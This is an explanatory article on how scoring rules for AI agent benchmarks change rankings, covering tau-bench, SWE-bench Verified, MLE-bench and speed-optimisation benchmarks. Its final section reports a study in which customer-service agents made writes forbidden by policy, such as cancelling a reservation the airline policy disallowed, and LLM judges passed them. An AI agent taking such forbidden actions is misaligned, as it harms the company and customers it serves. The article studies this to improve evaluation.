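# Metric-dependence of agent evaluation: how the scoring rule affects comparisons of AI agents

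## What an agent's benchmark score is made of, and how a comparison can reverse

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools and reading the result of each step before taking the next. Developers use agents to repair software, handle customers' requests and search for information. To compare agents, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for judging the work. Most benchmarks produce a single number, often the percentage of tasks completed, and people choosing an agent tend to treat it as a measure of the agent's quality.

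An agent's benchmark score depends on both what the agent did and the scoring rule, the procedure that converts recorded behaviour into a score. Agent evaluation is therefore metric-dependent, meaning that a comparison can reverse when the scoring rule changes. Replacing one defensible rule with another can move the second-place agent to first, even though neither agent's behaviour has changed. An intervention, which is a deliberate change to one agent such as new training or an added instruction file, can also help under one rule and harm under another.

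An agent's score also reflects both the language model and its scaffold, which consists of the prompts, the tools and the control logic that decides when to call the model again and when to stop. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that a leaderboard row is a result for the whole configuration, including its budget and stopping rule. On a subset of one software benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

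### From a run to a published number

Suppose an agent has to repair a bug in a software library. It receives the bug report and a copy of the code, opens some files, edits two of them, tests the result and stops. Each such attempt is called a run. The benchmark software records each run, and the record may include every command and its output, the final state of the files, the time and money spent, and whether the run ended normally or crashed.

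A grader then judges the run. The grader may be a suite of software tests, a comparison of two databases, a person, or an LLM judge (a language model instructed to read a run and return a verdict). The grader seldom uses the whole record, and the parts it doesn't use can't affect the score. Tests of a bug repair, for example, check only the final code, so an agent that found the fault at once gets the same mark as one that deleted half the library and then restored it. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) uses the term "view" for the part of the record that a particular analysis reads.

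Some runs produce no usable grade because the agent submits no repair, a server fails halfway, or an LLM judge returns text that the software cannot interpret. The evaluator can count such a run as a failure, leave it out or repeat it, and readers can rarely tell which. Masters and colleagues inspected the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models and agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Of the 51 entries in the audit (one repository had two parts that behaved differently), 31 dropped failures without a visible count, 11 included them in the score and 9 logged them elsewhere.

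Finally, an aggregation rule combines the results of many runs into one number. The usual rule is an average over tasks, but an evaluator may instead give each software project equal weight. An evaluator may also run each task several times and report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) or that all k succeed (pass^k). The grader, the treatment of missing runs and the aggregation rule make up the scoring rule. Changing any of them can change the quantity that the score estimates (the estimand).

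### Two recurring benchmark families

Much of the evidence on metric-dependence comes from customer service and software repair, because benchmarks in both fields have public records that other researchers can rescore.

Tau-bench (also written τ-bench), from the software company Sierra, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The agent talks with the customer, uses tools to read and change the company's database, and has to follow a written policy, for example on which tickets it may refund. At the end, the grader compares the database with a stored correct state, which is called a final-state check. Some tasks also require the agent to give the customer certain information. Two conversations with different wording can therefore both count as successes.

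Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended the design to telephone support, where the customer has tools too. The agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode instead of doing it itself. This version, tau2-bench, has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks, the last group sampled from 2,285 combinations that a program generated. It offers five kinds of check:

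- a comparison of databases
- conditions on the final state, such as whether the phone has service
- statements in ordinary language about what happened in the conversation
- information that the agent had to pass on
- a match against a list of expected actions

Each task uses some subset of these, and the telecom tasks use only the conditions on the final state, so "success" has several definitions within one benchmark. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes a further version, released in March 2026, that adds tests of document search and voice calls and corrects faulty tasks in the three older domains. The corrections make scores from before and after them hard to compare.

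Replacing the simulated customer changes the agent's behaviour as well as the score, because the customer is part of the run. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which success rates on tau-bench's retail tasks differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. To isolate the effect of a scoring rule, an evaluator therefore has to apply each rule to the same saved runs.

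SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software issues from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent sees the issue's text and the code as it was before a human programmer fixed it, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, which shows that the repair broke nothing else. The agent gets credit only if all of these tests pass, so a nearly correct repair gets none. To assemble the 500 tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench. The screening removed 68.3%, mostly for vague descriptions or for tests that could reject a valid repair.

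The screening did not catch every flawed task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. Engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, a sixth of the full benchmark. This rate can't be applied to the tasks outside the audit, because OpenAI had picked ones that models often failed. All the frontier models that the company tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, a sign that these had been in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after judging about 30% of the successor's tasks broken. Evaluators also don't all use the same 500 tasks. Epoch AI's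 *SWE-bench Verified* page gives scores on the 484 that the institute could validate on its own computers.

Old SWE-bench records are weak evidence of how good current agents are at programming, but they are still useful for studying how a scoring rule affects a comparison, because the recorded behaviour stays fixed while the rule changes.

### The arithmetic of a reversal

A reversal is a change in the sign of the difference between two agents' scores when the scoring rule changes. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares methods for working out which genes regulate which others, but its criterion for a reversal applies unchanged to agents. Let Δ₁ be the difference between the two scores under the first rule and Δ₂ the difference under the second. A reversal has occurred if Δ₁ × Δ₂ < 0. Equivalently,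 the shift Δ₂ − Δ₁ must be opposite in sign to Δ₁ and larger in magnitude. Kendiukhov concedes that this only restates the definition, but it is useful because it shows that a shift of two points can reverse a pair of agents one point apart but not a pair ten points apart.

In an invented case, a grader marks each of ten tasks from 0 to 1. The original agent completes five tasks fully and scores 0 on the other five. After a developer modifies the agent, it scores 0.8 on each of the ten.

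| | Original agent | Modified agent | Modified minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on the ten tasks | 1 on five, 0 on five | 0.8 on all ten | |
| Mean partial credit | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| All-or-nothing scoring | 50% | 0% | −50 points |

The modified agent scores 30 points higher than the original under mean partial credit, but 50 points lower under all-or-nothing scoring, where only a full mark counts. Both calculations are correct. If the tasks are market summaries and 0.8 means that one section in five is missing, most users would take the modified agent. But they would want the original if the tasks are bank transfers and 0.8 means that everything was right except the account number.

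### When every reasonable score gives the same order

For scoring rules that use the same outcome, the theory of decisions under risk gives an exact way to tell in advance whether a change of rule could reverse the ranking of two given agents.

Two agents can be compared by the share of tasks on which each scored at least x, for every x from 0 to 1. For the original agent, this share is 50% at every x above 0. For the modified agent, it is 100% up to 0.8 and 0% beyond. One agent's results show first-order stochastic dominance over the other's if its share is at least as high at every x and higher at some. Neither agent dominates here, because the modified agent's share is higher for x above 0 and up to 0.8, and the original agent's is higher after that.

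The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states that one distribution dominates another if and only if everyone who prefers more to less, and who ranks gambles by expected utility, prefers the first. For benchmarks, this result applies to any score that never falls when a mark rises and is averaged over the tasks. If one agent's distribution of marks dominates the other's, no such score can put the other agent ahead, though some may give a tie. If the distributions cross, each agent comes out ahead on at least one such score.

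In the ten-task case, the scoring rules differ only in how much a mark of 0.8 is worth. If a zero is worth 0, a full mark is worth 1, and a mark of 0.8 is worth v, the original agent averages 0.5 and the modified agent averages v, so the modified agent leads whenever v is above 0.5. Mean partial credit sets v at 0.8 and all-or-nothing scoring sets it at 0. Squaring each mark gives a v of 0.64, which still puts the modified agent ahead, but raising each mark to the fourth power gives about 0.41, which puts the original agent ahead.

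Suppose now that the modified agent completes five tasks fully and scores 0.8 on the other five. At every threshold, the share of tasks on which it scores at least that much is no lower than the original's, so it dominates. It leads 90% to 50% under mean partial credit and ties at 50% under all-or-nothing scoring. The size of its lead depends on the scoring rule, but no non-decreasing rule ranks the original higher.

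This guarantee holds only if both rules use the same outcome, on the same tasks, with the same weights. Suppose the modified agent, which dominates the original, costs $3 per task and the original costs $1. A rule based on success ranks the modified agent first, and a rule based on cost ranks the original first. This can happen without the curves crossing, because the distribution of marks contains no information about cost. Combining success and cost into one figure doesn't settle the order either, because the order then depends on how much the user values a completed task. If partial work counts in proportion, the modified agent's extra 0.4 of a task justifies the extra $2 only if a fully completed task is worth more than $5 to the user.

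*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test of dominance across several outcomes at once. The test compares language models on several metrics and accounts for how the metrics depend on one another. Dominance of this kind is a demanding standard, because if one agent succeeds more often but costs more than another, neither can dominate. The same difficulty arises when one grader judges success by the final database and another by the sequence of tool calls, since an agent that leads under the first grader may not lead under the second.

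### Changes that are not reversals

Many findings about scoring rules concern changes in the level of scores, which can leave the ranking unchanged. Masters and colleagues cite the case of LLaMA-65B, an older language model that scored 63.7 on a multiple-choice test of knowledge under one evaluation program and 48.8 under another, because the programs used different prompts and different ways of extracting the answer. A gap of 14.9 points is alarming to anyone who compares scores across publications, but the ranking would not change if the second program lowered every model's score by the same amount.

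A scoring rule can also change the size of a lead. Masters and colleagues compared two SWE-bench Verified submissions that used GPT-4o in different scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless. SWE-agent had submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless for only 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing repairs counted as failures. Excluding missing repairs raised SWE-agent's score more than Agentless's and shrank the lead to 13.3 points. By the criterion above, this 2.3-point shift was far too small to reverse the pair's order, but it would have been enough to reverse many pairs at the top of a crowded leaderboard.

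The top submissions on such leaderboards, though, often have no established order to reverse. Huang examined two leading SWE-bench Verified submissions with success rates of 79.2% and 78.8%, or 396 and 394 solved tasks out of 500. If the 500 tasks are treated as a random sample of possible tasks, each rate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about 1.8 points. Huang then checked whether each of the 45 pairs among the top ten submissions met two criteria: a 95% interval for the difference that excluded zero, and a difference of at least 2 points. Thirty-nine pairs failed at least one of these criteria, and no pair passed when Huang used a stricter interval that allows for making 45 comparisons at once. The 2-point margin is Huang's own convention, and a smaller one might have let a few more pairs pass the first test, but the stricter intervals did not depend on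 it.

Few benchmark papers give readers what they need to run such a check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

When an evaluator scores one set of saved runs by two fixed rules, the change of rule adds no randomness, so if the difference between two agents changes sign, that reversal is a fact about those runs. Concluding that the agents would also change places on fresh tasks requires both differences to be distinguishable from zero despite the noise in the runs. A lead of 0.4 points under one rule and a deficit of 0.4 under another are better described as two near-ties.

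### Reliability and construct validity

Even when a reversal is real and too large to be noise, the evaluator still has to decide which rule to trust. Measurement theory separates two properties that matter for this decision. Reliability is agreement between measurements made under the same conditions. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to represent, called the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs. Mathematical skill, for example, can't be measured directly the way a person's height can, so researchers look for indirect evidence. Two tests of mathematics should rank models similarly, and each should agree less well with a test of geography.

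A measure can be highly reliable and still have poor validity, as tau-bench's airline tasks show. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) scored an agent that returned only empty responses. It succeeded on 38% of the tasks, ahead of a working agent based on GPT-4o. The benchmark includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed under the policy. The correct outcome for these requests is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. A second test would give 38% again because nothing in the procedure varies, but the score is nearly worthless as a measure of whether an agent can apply an airline's rules.

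Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability in question. The empty agent is an example of a failure of task validity. Outcome validity requires that the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent has done the task, so it fails when an incorrect software repair passes an incomplete set of tests. Of ten well-known agent benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

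Agreement among raters does not fix such faults because, as Caban notes, raters can agree perfectly about tasks that misrepresent the capability being tested. Caban adds that the usual agreement statistics do not apply to many agent benchmarks, because a single fixed program does all the grading. Caban suggests multiplying together the share of validity preserved at each stage of an evaluation. If task design preserves 70%, the simulated user 80% and the grader 75%, then at most 42% remains. Those percentages are illustrative, and Caban offers the formula as a rough conceptual bound, so it is better evidence that errors can accumulate than of their size in any real benchmark.

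Researchers also use "reliability" for a property of agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a reliable agent as one that gives similar results when it repeats a task under identical conditions. With enough runs, an evaluator can measure even an erratic agent very precisely, and the agent that returned empty responses was perfectly consistent.

A reversal does not by itself prove that either scoring rule is invalid, because the two rules may measure different kinds of success. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that "success" in customer service covers at least three things: whether the agent dealt with the request, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to commit to an action at all. To choose between graders that assess different parts of this list, a reader needs to know which construct each was built to measure and what evidence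 there is that it does. Bean and colleagues reviewed papers up to 2024 on many kinds of benchmarks, not only those for agents, and found that 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity.

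## Scoring the same saved outputs again: customer service, Kaggle and code speed

When researchers publish their agents' saved runs, others can score those runs with a second rule and see whether the agents' ranking changes. Masters and colleagues did this in May 2026 with public records from six benchmarks. They reran no models and used only scoring rules already in public use. On one benchmark, tau-bench, changing the rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

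### Grading the database or the tool calls

Tau-bench's official grader, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues designed, checks the final state of the database. Masters and colleagues also scored the saved runs with graders that check the agent's tool calls. A sequence grader compares the calls, in order, with a reference list, while a set grader ignores the order.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel one order and change the delivery address on another, and the reference list puts the cancellation first. An agent that changes the address first ends with the same database, so it passes the final-state check. It also passes the set grader, which ignores order, but fails the sequence grader. An agent that makes a lookup that isn't on the reference list can fail both tool-call graders, even though a lookup doesn't change the database. A set grader can also be too lenient if it ignores repeated calls,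 because it then passes an agent that issued the same refund twice and left the database wrong.

An agent that makes exactly the reference calls ends with the reference database. Leaving aside tasks that also require the agent to tell the customer something, switching from the final-state check to a strict sequence grader can therefore only remove successes. It removes those in which the agent reached the right database through a different sequence of calls. Two models change places if the leader loses more of these successes than the other model does, by a margin larger than its original lead.

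Changing the grader changed reported scores by 16.9 percentage points. Masters and colleagues do not give each model's score under each grader or say which model led under which, so the size of the lead under either grader is unknown. It can't be inferred from the 16.9 points, which measure how much a score changed between graders.

Other runs of the same two models suggest that they were close. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 68.70% and GPT-4o at 62.61%, or 79 and 72 successes out of 115 tasks. This seven-task lead is about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent samples, and a new grader could reverse it without treating the two models very differently. But Masters and colleagues re-graded different runs, so these results don't settle which model led in theirs.

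Both models date from 2024, two years before the re-grading, and newer ones do better. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 79.5% on a cleaned set of the airline tasks. The tasks needed cleaning because 24 of the original 50 have known faults, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. A wrong key can cause scoring errors in both a final-state check and a tool-call grader. The swap is good evidence that changing the grader can reverse the ranking of two leading models, but it is little help in judging which of them was better at customer service.

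### Smaller shifts, and a large one on Kaggle

Re-grading the other five benchmarks changed the level of scores or the size of a gap. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, scores moved by 0.6 points when a different program ran the tests or extracted the answers. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they moved by 1.0 point. On BrowseComp, where agents search the web for short answers that are hard to find, four graders scored the same 5,064 answers. Their scores differed by up to 4.17 points, and they disagreed about 274 answers. In 26 cases an LLM judge failed on an answer that exactly matched the stored one. In the earlier comparison of SWE-agent and Agentless on SWE-bench Verified, the treatment of missing repairs accounted for 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap.

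The largest shift, 20.9 points, came from MLE-bench, which consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the machine-learning model with the best predictions. The agent trains a model and submits its predictions, and the grader calculates where the result would have placed among the human entrants. For the archived submissions that Masters and colleagues scored, the pass rate was 34.2% when passing meant beating the median entrant and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal.

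Winning a medal is much harder than beating the median. According to *When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, medals go to the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 places with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 10% with 1,000 or more. In the larger competitions, Kaggle awards gold to the top ten places plus 0.2% of the number of teams. With 2,000 teams, about 1,000 would therefore beat the median, 200 would win a medal of any kind, and 14 would win gold.

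The benchmark's own headline measure is a third rule. The *MLE-bench* repository recommends reporting the share of attempts that earn any medal, averaged over at least three repetitions. For the archived submissions, this share must lie between the gold rate of 13.3% and the above-median rate of 34.2%, because every gold is a medal and every medal position is above the median.

All three rules set a threshold on the same scale, an agent's place in the competition, so they can rank two agents in opposite orders only if the agents' distributions of places cross. For example, an agent that always finishes in the top third would beat an erratic agent that sometimes comes first and often comes last under the median rule, but would lose to it under the gold rule. Masters and colleagues report a fall in the overall pass rate, which is a change in the level of scores. Agents' medal rates can't safely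 be compared with people's, because MLE-bench awards medals in all its competitions, while Kaggle doesn't award them in some types of competition.

Masters and colleagues conclude that scores depend more on the rule as tasks become more complex. This is plausible, since the person who writes the grader has more choices to make for a long run than for a short answer. But their six cases can't establish it, because the rules differed more in some cases than in others. Two programs that extract a multiple-choice answer are meant to do the same thing, whereas the median and gold rules deliberately define success differently.

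### Fifty repositories and 37 discrepancies

Outputs can be re-graded only if someone has saved them, and readers of most scores have to rely on whatever the evaluation software did. The audit of 50 repositories also records what individual programs do when something goes wrong. FastChat, the software behind a chatbot test called MT-Bench, assigns a rating of −1 when it can't find a score in an LLM judge's reply, then excludes those ratings from the average. In the same situation, promptfoo gives a zero. The official SWE-bench software counts a time-out in the middle of a test as a failure, but the software of two scaffolds, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, can leave the affected task out of the submission.

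Such choices can reverse the ranking of two agents when one fails in this way more often than the other. Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and never crashes, while a second solves 55 and crashes on 20. If crashes count as failures, the first leads 60% to 55%. If the software drops them, the second scores 55 out of 80 and leads 69% to 60%.

Masters and colleagues also catalogued 37 discrepancies between reporting conventions. Twenty-two concern task success, nine concern cost or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and six concern time. By their classification, only five of the 37 apply two conventions to the same output, and so show how a rule changes the score of fixed behaviour. Thirteen compare the same model on the same work across separate runs or reports, 12 involve one metric name with two definitions, and seven are contrasts within a single program.

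Four of the five same-output cases are about cost. Two conventions gave 260,421 and 130,213 input tokens for the same request because they treated stored text from earlier requests differently. SWE-agent adds up the cost of every attempt at a task and mini-swe-agent counts only the last, which raises SWE-agent's figure by 30% to 100% on tasks with retries. The fifth case, the 15.6-point gap between SWE-agent and Agentless, doesn't belong in this group because the two agents wrote different repairs. The catalogue is therefore strong evidence that conventions vary and that cost figures from different programs are hard to compare, but the evidence for a reversal comes from the tau-bench re-grading.

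### Two ways to score faster code

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) gives results for each agent, which allows a closer look at a reversal. It examines two benchmarks, GSO, with 102 tasks, and SWE-fficiency, with 498. In both, an agent has to make existing software run faster without breaking it. For each task, the benchmark stores a reference patch, a set of code changes that had already made the same software faster.

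Suppose a program takes 60 seconds originally, 10 seconds with the reference patch and 12 seconds with the agent's patch. The speedup is 6 for the reference patch and 5 for the agent's, so the agent's speed ratio is 5 divided by 6, or about 0.83.

GSO uses a threshold. A task counts as a success if the agent's patch is correct and its speedup matches or exceeds the reference, and the score is the percentage of successes. A ratio of 0.83 earns nothing. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit by taking the harmonic mean of the ratios. For N tasks with ratios r₁ to r_N, the score is

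N ÷ (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N),

where any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001. A task that matches the reference adds 1 to the sum in brackets, and a lower sum means a higher score. A ratio of 0.5 adds 2, a ratio of 0.01 adds 100, and a ratio at the floor adds 1,000. The gain from beating the reference is much smaller. A patch ten times as fast as the reference adds 0.1 instead of 1, and no patch, however fast, can save a full unit.

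Two invented agents with four tasks each show how the rules can give different results. The threshold is 0.95, so a patch passes if it falls short of the reference by no more than 5%. A threshold of 1 gives the same result.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed ratios | 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Tasks at 0.95 or above | 75% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean | 4 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.31 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 |
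| Harmonic mean with a floor of 0.5 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 |

Agent A wins easily under the threshold but loses under the harmonic mean, because its one slow program adds 10 to a sum of 13. The harmonic mean has a practical basis, since dividing 1 by the speed ratio gives the agent's running time as a multiple of the reference's. If each program takes one minute with the reference patch, agent A's four programs take 13 minutes in total and agent B's take 8, so running all four in sequence is faster with agent B's versions.

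### Eight submissions under several rules

Eight submissions appear on both leaderboards, all using the OpenHands scaffold with different models. The table gives their official ranks and two other rankings of the same SWE-fficiency outputs. For the first, Chen and colleagues kept the harmonic mean but raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5. The second ranks the submissions by Chen and colleagues' count of tasks on which each one beat the reference patch.

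| Model | GSO, official | SWE-fficiency, official | SWE-fficiency, floor of 0.5 | SWE-fficiency, tasks faster than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 (258 tasks) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 (259) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 (212) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 (235) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 (164) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 (185) |
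| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 (228) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 (38) |

The two official rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.452, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones, and they disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs. To find out how much of this disagreement came from the scoring rules, Chen and colleagues applied each benchmark's rule to the other's saved outputs. When they scored the SWE-fficiency outputs by GSO's threshold rule, the correlation with GSO's official ranking rose to 0.762, and the disagreements fell to 6 pairs. But when they scored the available GSO outputs by SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean, the correlation with SWE-fficiency's official ranking fell to 0.238, and the disagreements rose to 11 pairs.

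None of these three comparisons isolates the scoring rule, because each one is between results on different tasks, GSO's and SWE-fficiency's. If the rules had caused all the disagreement, scoring both benchmarks by the same rule, whichever it was, should have removed it. Scoring both by the harmonic mean increased the disagreement, probably because a few very slow tasks dominate each benchmark's score and those tasks differ between the two. Eight submissions are also too few for a stable correlation. Leaving out GPT-5 alone raises the official correlation from 0.452 to 0.79.

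The three SWE-fficiency columns are computed from the same outputs, so differences between them come from the scoring rule alone. Replacing the official harmonic mean with the number of tasks faster than the reference reverses 11 of the 28 pairs, coincidentally the same number as above. Raising the floor to 0.5 reverses 8 pairs and brings the ranking very close to GSO's official one (correlation 0.90). Much of the disagreement between the two leaderboards therefore comes from the penalty for very slow tasks.

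Most of that penalty comes from a few tasks. For each of the eight submissions, the ten worst tasks out of 498 account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum that determines the official score. One Claude Opus 4.5 task, with a ratio of 0.00134, adds about 746 to its sum, a third of the total. Without that task, its score would be about 0.34 instead of 0.225. GPT-5 ranks just above Claude Opus 4.6, with a score of 0.1571 against 0.1553. Their sums differ by about 37, which is as much as a single task with a ratio of 0.027 would add.

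An agent can get a ratio this low without slowing the software down, because SWE-fficiency treats a failed or incorrect patch as if the agent had changed nothing, which gives it a speedup of 1. The ratio is then 1 divided by the reference's speedup. A failure adds 1.5 to the sum if the reference made the program 1.5 times as fast, and 700 if the reference made it 700 times as fast. This is reasonable in terms of running time, because the user misses a 700-fold improvement, but it makes an agent's rank depend heavily on whether it succeeds on the few tasks where enormous speedups are possible.

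Some of the reversed pairs are near-ties. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 swap order when agents are ranked by how many tasks they solve faster than the reference, but they are only one task apart on that count. The reversal between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 is larger. Claude Opus 4.5 leads by 0.225 to 0.148 on the official score but beats the reference on 47 fewer tasks than GPT-5.2, a gap of about three standard errors. Because a few tasks carry so much weight in the official score, Claude Opus 4.5's lead is weak evidence of which of the two would lead on a new set of tasks.

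The dominance result from decision theory applies here too, because neither rule lowers a score when a speed ratio r rises. Ranking agents by the harmonic mean is the same as ranking them by the average of −1/r. In each reversed pair, the two distributions of speed ratios must therefore cross, as they do when one submission matches the reference more often and the other has fewer very slow results.

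Threshold scoring has a different weakness, which is its sensitivity to timing noise. Claude Opus 4.6's median ratio on SWE-fficiency is 1.006, almost exactly the speed of the reference, so a small measurement error can turn a success into a failure. Chen and colleagues reran the reference patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. In all 12 runs, 91 of GSO's 102 reference patches and 470 of SWE-fficiency's 498 were faster than the original code. Each benchmark also has a stricter criterion for admitting a task, such as a minimum speedup, which only 39 GSO patches and 411 SWE-fficiency patches met every time. The harmonic mean is less sensitive near a ratio of 1, where a 2% timing error changes a task's contribution by only about 0.02.

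### Matching the rule to the use

The final-state check suits a shop that cares only whether the right order ended up cancelled. A sequence grader is better where the procedure also matters, for example if the agent has to confirm a customer's identity before it changes an account. But the reference list has to cover every acceptable route, or the grader will penalize agents that take a valid route missing from it. For Kaggle tasks, the gold rule is suited to judging whether an agent can compete with the best specialists. The median rule is more useful to someone who needs a decent model and has no specialist to ask.

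For faster code, a threshold suits a company that wants to know how often an agent could replace an expert, provided that a developer times each patch and discards the ones that fall short. Discarding a patch wastes little more than the developer's time, so one bad result need not outweigh hundreds of good ones. A threshold is a poor choice for someone who would welcome any improvement, because a patch that makes a program five times as fast gets no credit when the reference makes it six times as fast. Chen and colleagues also suggest the median speedup for users who don't need a strong penalty for the worst cases.

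The harmonic mean suits a user who will install all the patches and pay for the computing time, but it gives every program equal weight. Agent B came out ahead in the four-task example because each program ran once. If the three programs that agent A optimized well run 100 times a day and the slow one runs once, agent A's versions take a total of 310 minutes a day and agent B's take 602.

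## Safety checks on a customer-service agent, seen by four evaluators

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Sungbin Im, November 2026) examines the effect of adding safety checks that run before a customer-service agent changes a company's database. Im recorded 2,160 runs on tau2-bench and scored each in four ways. An LLM judge and the benchmark's own final-state check disagreed on 44% of the runs, mostly because the judge passed runs that the final-state check failed.

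### The gates and the runs

In one airline run, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow it, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The cancellation is a write, an action that changes the database. A write is forbidden if the agent should have changed nothing in that task.

Im tested three safety checks, or gates, that intervene before a write. There were four conditions:

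- **No gates.** Every write goes ahead.
- **Verification.** A second language model checks the proposed write against the policy and the evidence. It can record an objection, but the write still goes ahead.
- **Verification and correction.** The agent receives the objection and can revise the write up to twice. If the checker still objects, the last version goes ahead.
- **Verification, correction and safe termination.** If the checker still objects after the revisions, the software blocks the write and ends the run.

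The experiment used 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Two agents, one based on GPT-4.1 and one on GPT-4.1 mini, attempted each task three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,160 runs. Both models date from April 2025, so their rates of forbidden writes are poor evidence about current agents.

### Four graders for one run

| Grader | What it uses | When a run passes |
|---|---|---|
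| Final-state check | The final database, a stored correct state and a list of required actions | The outcome matches the stored answer |
| LLM judge | The conversation and the tool calls | The model considers the task completed |
| LLM judge with the policy | The same, plus the airline's or shop's policy document | The model considers the task completed |
| Write rule | Whether the task calls for a write, and whether the agent made one | Both are true or neither is |

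The final-state check fails the run with the forbidden cancellation because the reservation should still exist. The LLM judge passes it. The write rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, fails it and also identifies the error as a write when the task called for none. The rule doesn't use a language model. It is deliberately crude, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation passes if the task called for some write.

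Both judges used GPT-4.1 mini. Each judge read every run twice, and the run passed if at least one of the two verdicts was a pass.

### A consistent judge that passes almost everything

The LLM judge's two verdicts on the same run matched 98.2% of the time, but its overall verdict matched the final-state check on 56.2% of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the final-state check failed. It failed only 17 runs that the check passed.

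By these counts, the judge passed 2,065 runs, or 95.6%. A grader that passed every run would have agreed with the final-state check on 53.4%, less than three points below the judge's agreement rate. The high pass rate also makes the judge's consistency less impressive, because two graders that each passed 95% of runs at random would agree with each other about 90% of the time.

Because stored answers can be wrong too, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs by hand, without seeing the graders' verdicts. They gave each run a separate label for each of Im's three kinds of success: handling the request, following the policy, and deciding correctly whether to make a write. They then resolved their disagreements, which affected 62 runs. Because the sample deliberately included different patterns of disagreement between graders, Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs.

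The final-state check agreed with the human labels about whether the agent had handled the request correctly on an estimated 81.8% of runs, and the write rule agreed on 76.6%. The judge agreed on 58.4% without the policy document and 62.2% with it. Almost all of the judge's errors were incorrect passes. Without the policy, it wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%.

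The labels for policy compliance are less reliable. The two people agreed on 65% of runs at first and on 74% after clarifying the criterion. No automatic grader graded compliance better than simply labeling every run compliant, which would be right on an estimated 68.8% of runs.

### Eleven forbidden writes

The human labels confirmed forbidden writes in 11 of the 120 runs. The final-state check and the write rule failed all 11, and the GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all 11 with or without the policy. The judge may have lacked the evidence to catch them, because it had received shortened transcripts for 57 of the 120 runs. Im repeated the test with complete transcripts and added two stronger judges.

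| Grader | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write rule | 0 | 2 |
| Final-state check | 0 | 9 |

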